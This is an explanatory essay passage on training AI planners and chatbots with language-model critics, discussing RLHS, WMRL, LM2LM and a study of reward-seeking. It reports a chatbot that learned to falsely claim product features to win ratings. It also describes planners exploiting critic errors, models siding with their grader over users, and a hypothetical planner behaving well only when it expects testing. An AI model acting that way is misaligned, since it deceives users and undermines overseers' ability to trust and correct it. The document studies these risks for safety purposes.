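People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by making raters too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead collected ratings after simulating the consequences of the advice.

In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. A larger language model plays the shopper. With immediate feedback, the simulated shopper says which of two conversations was better. With hindsight feedback, it does so after deciding what to buy and learning from a simulator whether the product meets the requirement. The chatbot then trains on these preferences.

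The researchers also calculated the true value of each decision. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one. The table shows the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B.

| Feedback used in training | Shopper's rating (−1 to 1) | True value |
|---|---|---|
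| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim features that the products lacked. In a study, 200 people at first rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65 for immediate feedback and was 3.71 for hindsight.

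Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does limited harm if it isn't shown the conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence the simulator's errors. The last row of the table supports this, since the true value was still positive with the weaker simulator. But hiding the conversation only removes the reward for persuasion. If the simulator wrongly assumed that every television from one brand had 8K resolution, the chatbot would still get high ratings by recommending that brand.

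A plan critic is more exposed to this problem because it has to read the plan. Developers can remove the arguments for the plan, much as Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its reviewer. But if the critic overrates new buildings, a planner trained on its scores will still learn to propose them.

### Rescaling the predictions

Two systems from 2026 train a planner on a language model's predictions and use some real results to correct them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, built WMRL, which trains an agent to write programs for Kaggle contests. Running the programs takes most of the computing time, so a fixed copy of the agent's original model predicts their scores instead. A training step works like this:

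1. The agent writes eight programs for each of eight tasks.
2. The fixed model predicts the score of all 64 programs.
3. The system also runs all eight programs for at least one task, which gives pairs of predicted and actual scores.
4. A curve fitted to these pairs converts the other predictions into more realistic scores. The system first fits the curve after 200 pairs and refits it after every 64 new ones. With one task run per step, that means after 25 steps and then every eight.
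5. Each program's reward is its score minus the average for its task. Tasks with real scores get up to four times the weight of the others, and more when recent predictions have been less accurate.

The next table shows the agents' average position on the leaderboards of 14 contests not used in training, as a percentile (higher is better).

| Reward used in training | 4-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours | 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours |
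|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.3 | | 9.6 | |
| Real scores only | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| WMRL | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

WMRL did better than training on real scores alone and, for the larger agent, used less than a third of the computing time. When Yang and colleagues mixed real and predicted scores without the corrections, the agents reached only 13.5 and 16.8.

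The curve can't correct every kind of error, because it never reverses the order of two predictions. If programs with very high predicted scores turn out no better than average ones, the curve flattens and the agent stops gaining from producing them. But the curve can't lower the score of one overrated technique without also lowering equally high predictions for other techniques. The paper's proof that WMRL removes the predictor's bias assumes that such a curve can correct that bias. Only the extra weight on real scores guards against other errors.

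### Correcting the critic's records

LM2LM, the system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, can correct the critic's mistakes about particular ideas. Its planner, Qwen3.8-27B, learns to propose changes to how small language models are trained. Its critic, GPT-6 Sol, predicts how much each change would help. The critic is not trained. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, its prompt contains the results of real runs, starting with 100.

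Every eight training steps, the planner writes eight proposals for each of 256 situations. Each situation consists of a model to improve and the results of earlier attempts. The critic predicts the gain from each proposal, and the planner trains on these predictions. Repeats of earlier ideas rank below new ones, and less common ideas get a small bonus. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers run 31, 38 and 31 of the highest-rated recent proposals, respectively, and add the results to the critic's records.

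Some of the planner's proposals changed how much text Nanochat processes between weight updates. The critic wrongly predicted that this would help. At the first check, the researchers ran seven proposals that included the change, and five made the model worse. The critic then began scoring the change as harmful, and by step 64 only 8% of the planner's Nanochat proposals used it. In a comparison run where the critic kept its original records, the share rose from about 30% to 79%.

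Without new records, the critic's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than chance. With updated records, its accuracy stayed at 61% or above. The two planners were writing different proposals by then, so the researchers also had the critic score the same proposals with each set of records. At step 96, it was right 46% of the time with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

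On new tasks with ordinary language models, LM2LM's proposals improved the score by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte. The untrained planner's proposals made it worse by 0.0079, while GPT-6 Sol, given 300 real results to read, wrote proposals that improved it by 0.0062. But LM2LM did better than GPT-6 Sol in only 52% of situations, and about 70% of its average lead came from one of the four model families. On Nanochat, LM2LM's proposals still made the score slightly worse on average.

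### A planner that aims at the grader

In both systems, training can favor plans that exploit the critic's errors even if the planner knows nothing about the critic. A planner that deliberately tried to please the critic would be harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tested whether training makes models try to please their grader.

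Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training, and trained them on made-up documents stating that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. If a model learned only that its grader liked a certain coding style, it might adopt the style because it believed users liked it too. Later versions sided more with the grader.

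If the same happens to a planner, it could use what it knows about critics in general. For example, if it has read that language models trust optimistic reports, it could cite such reports in its first plan for a new hospital, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. Adding real results to the critic's records would correct individual mistakes, but the planner would still look for others. A planner that could tell which plans people would test might propose good plans only in those cases, so the choice of tests should be hard to predict. The evidence comes from one training run of one model, so the strength of this tendency in a planner is uncertain.

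### How many plans to run

WMRL ran the programs for about 10% of its tasks. LM2LM's critic scored about 24,600 proposals in 96 steps, and the researchers ran 100 of them, or 0.4%. Including the 100 initial records, LM2LM used 200 real runs. Neither study varied only the share of real runs, so neither establishes a minimum. But LM2LM shows that long training can fail badly if no proposals are checked, and that checking less than 1% of them can be enough to keep the critic better than chance.

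Which proposals the researchers ran also seemed to matter. They compared three ways of using 200 real runs:

| How the second 100 runs were chosen | Average improvement (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals during training | 0.0171 |
| Random experiments added before training | 0.0148 |
| Random proposals during training | 0.0108 |

The evidence for checking the highest-rated proposals instead of random ones is weaker than these averages suggest. The whole difference between the two methods came from one model family, OLMo, and mostly from one misleading record. A randomly chosen change happened to work well on one OLMo task, so the critic began to recommend it for others. The change then appeared in 53% of the planner's proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it made the score worse on average. Testing it on a second task before adding it to the records might have prevented this.

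A developer could run mostly highly rated plans to catch the errors that training would exploit, plus a few random ones to measure the critic's overall accuracy, including how often it underrates good plans. If the critic's ranking of the latest plans is close to chance, training should stop until the critic has better records. The accuracy of that ranking is a better guide to how many plans to run than a fixed percentage, because the number needed depends on how far training has moved the planner's plans from those in the critic's records.

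Even LM2LM's small share of runs would be too much for most hospitals. One hundred runs would mean 100 trials of hospital plans, each lasting about a year, and the planner's training would have to pause for a year at each of the three checks. The results would also be much noisier than in a machine-learning experiment. A hospital group would do better not to train the planner on the critic's scores, and to have the critic choose among a few dozen drafts instead.
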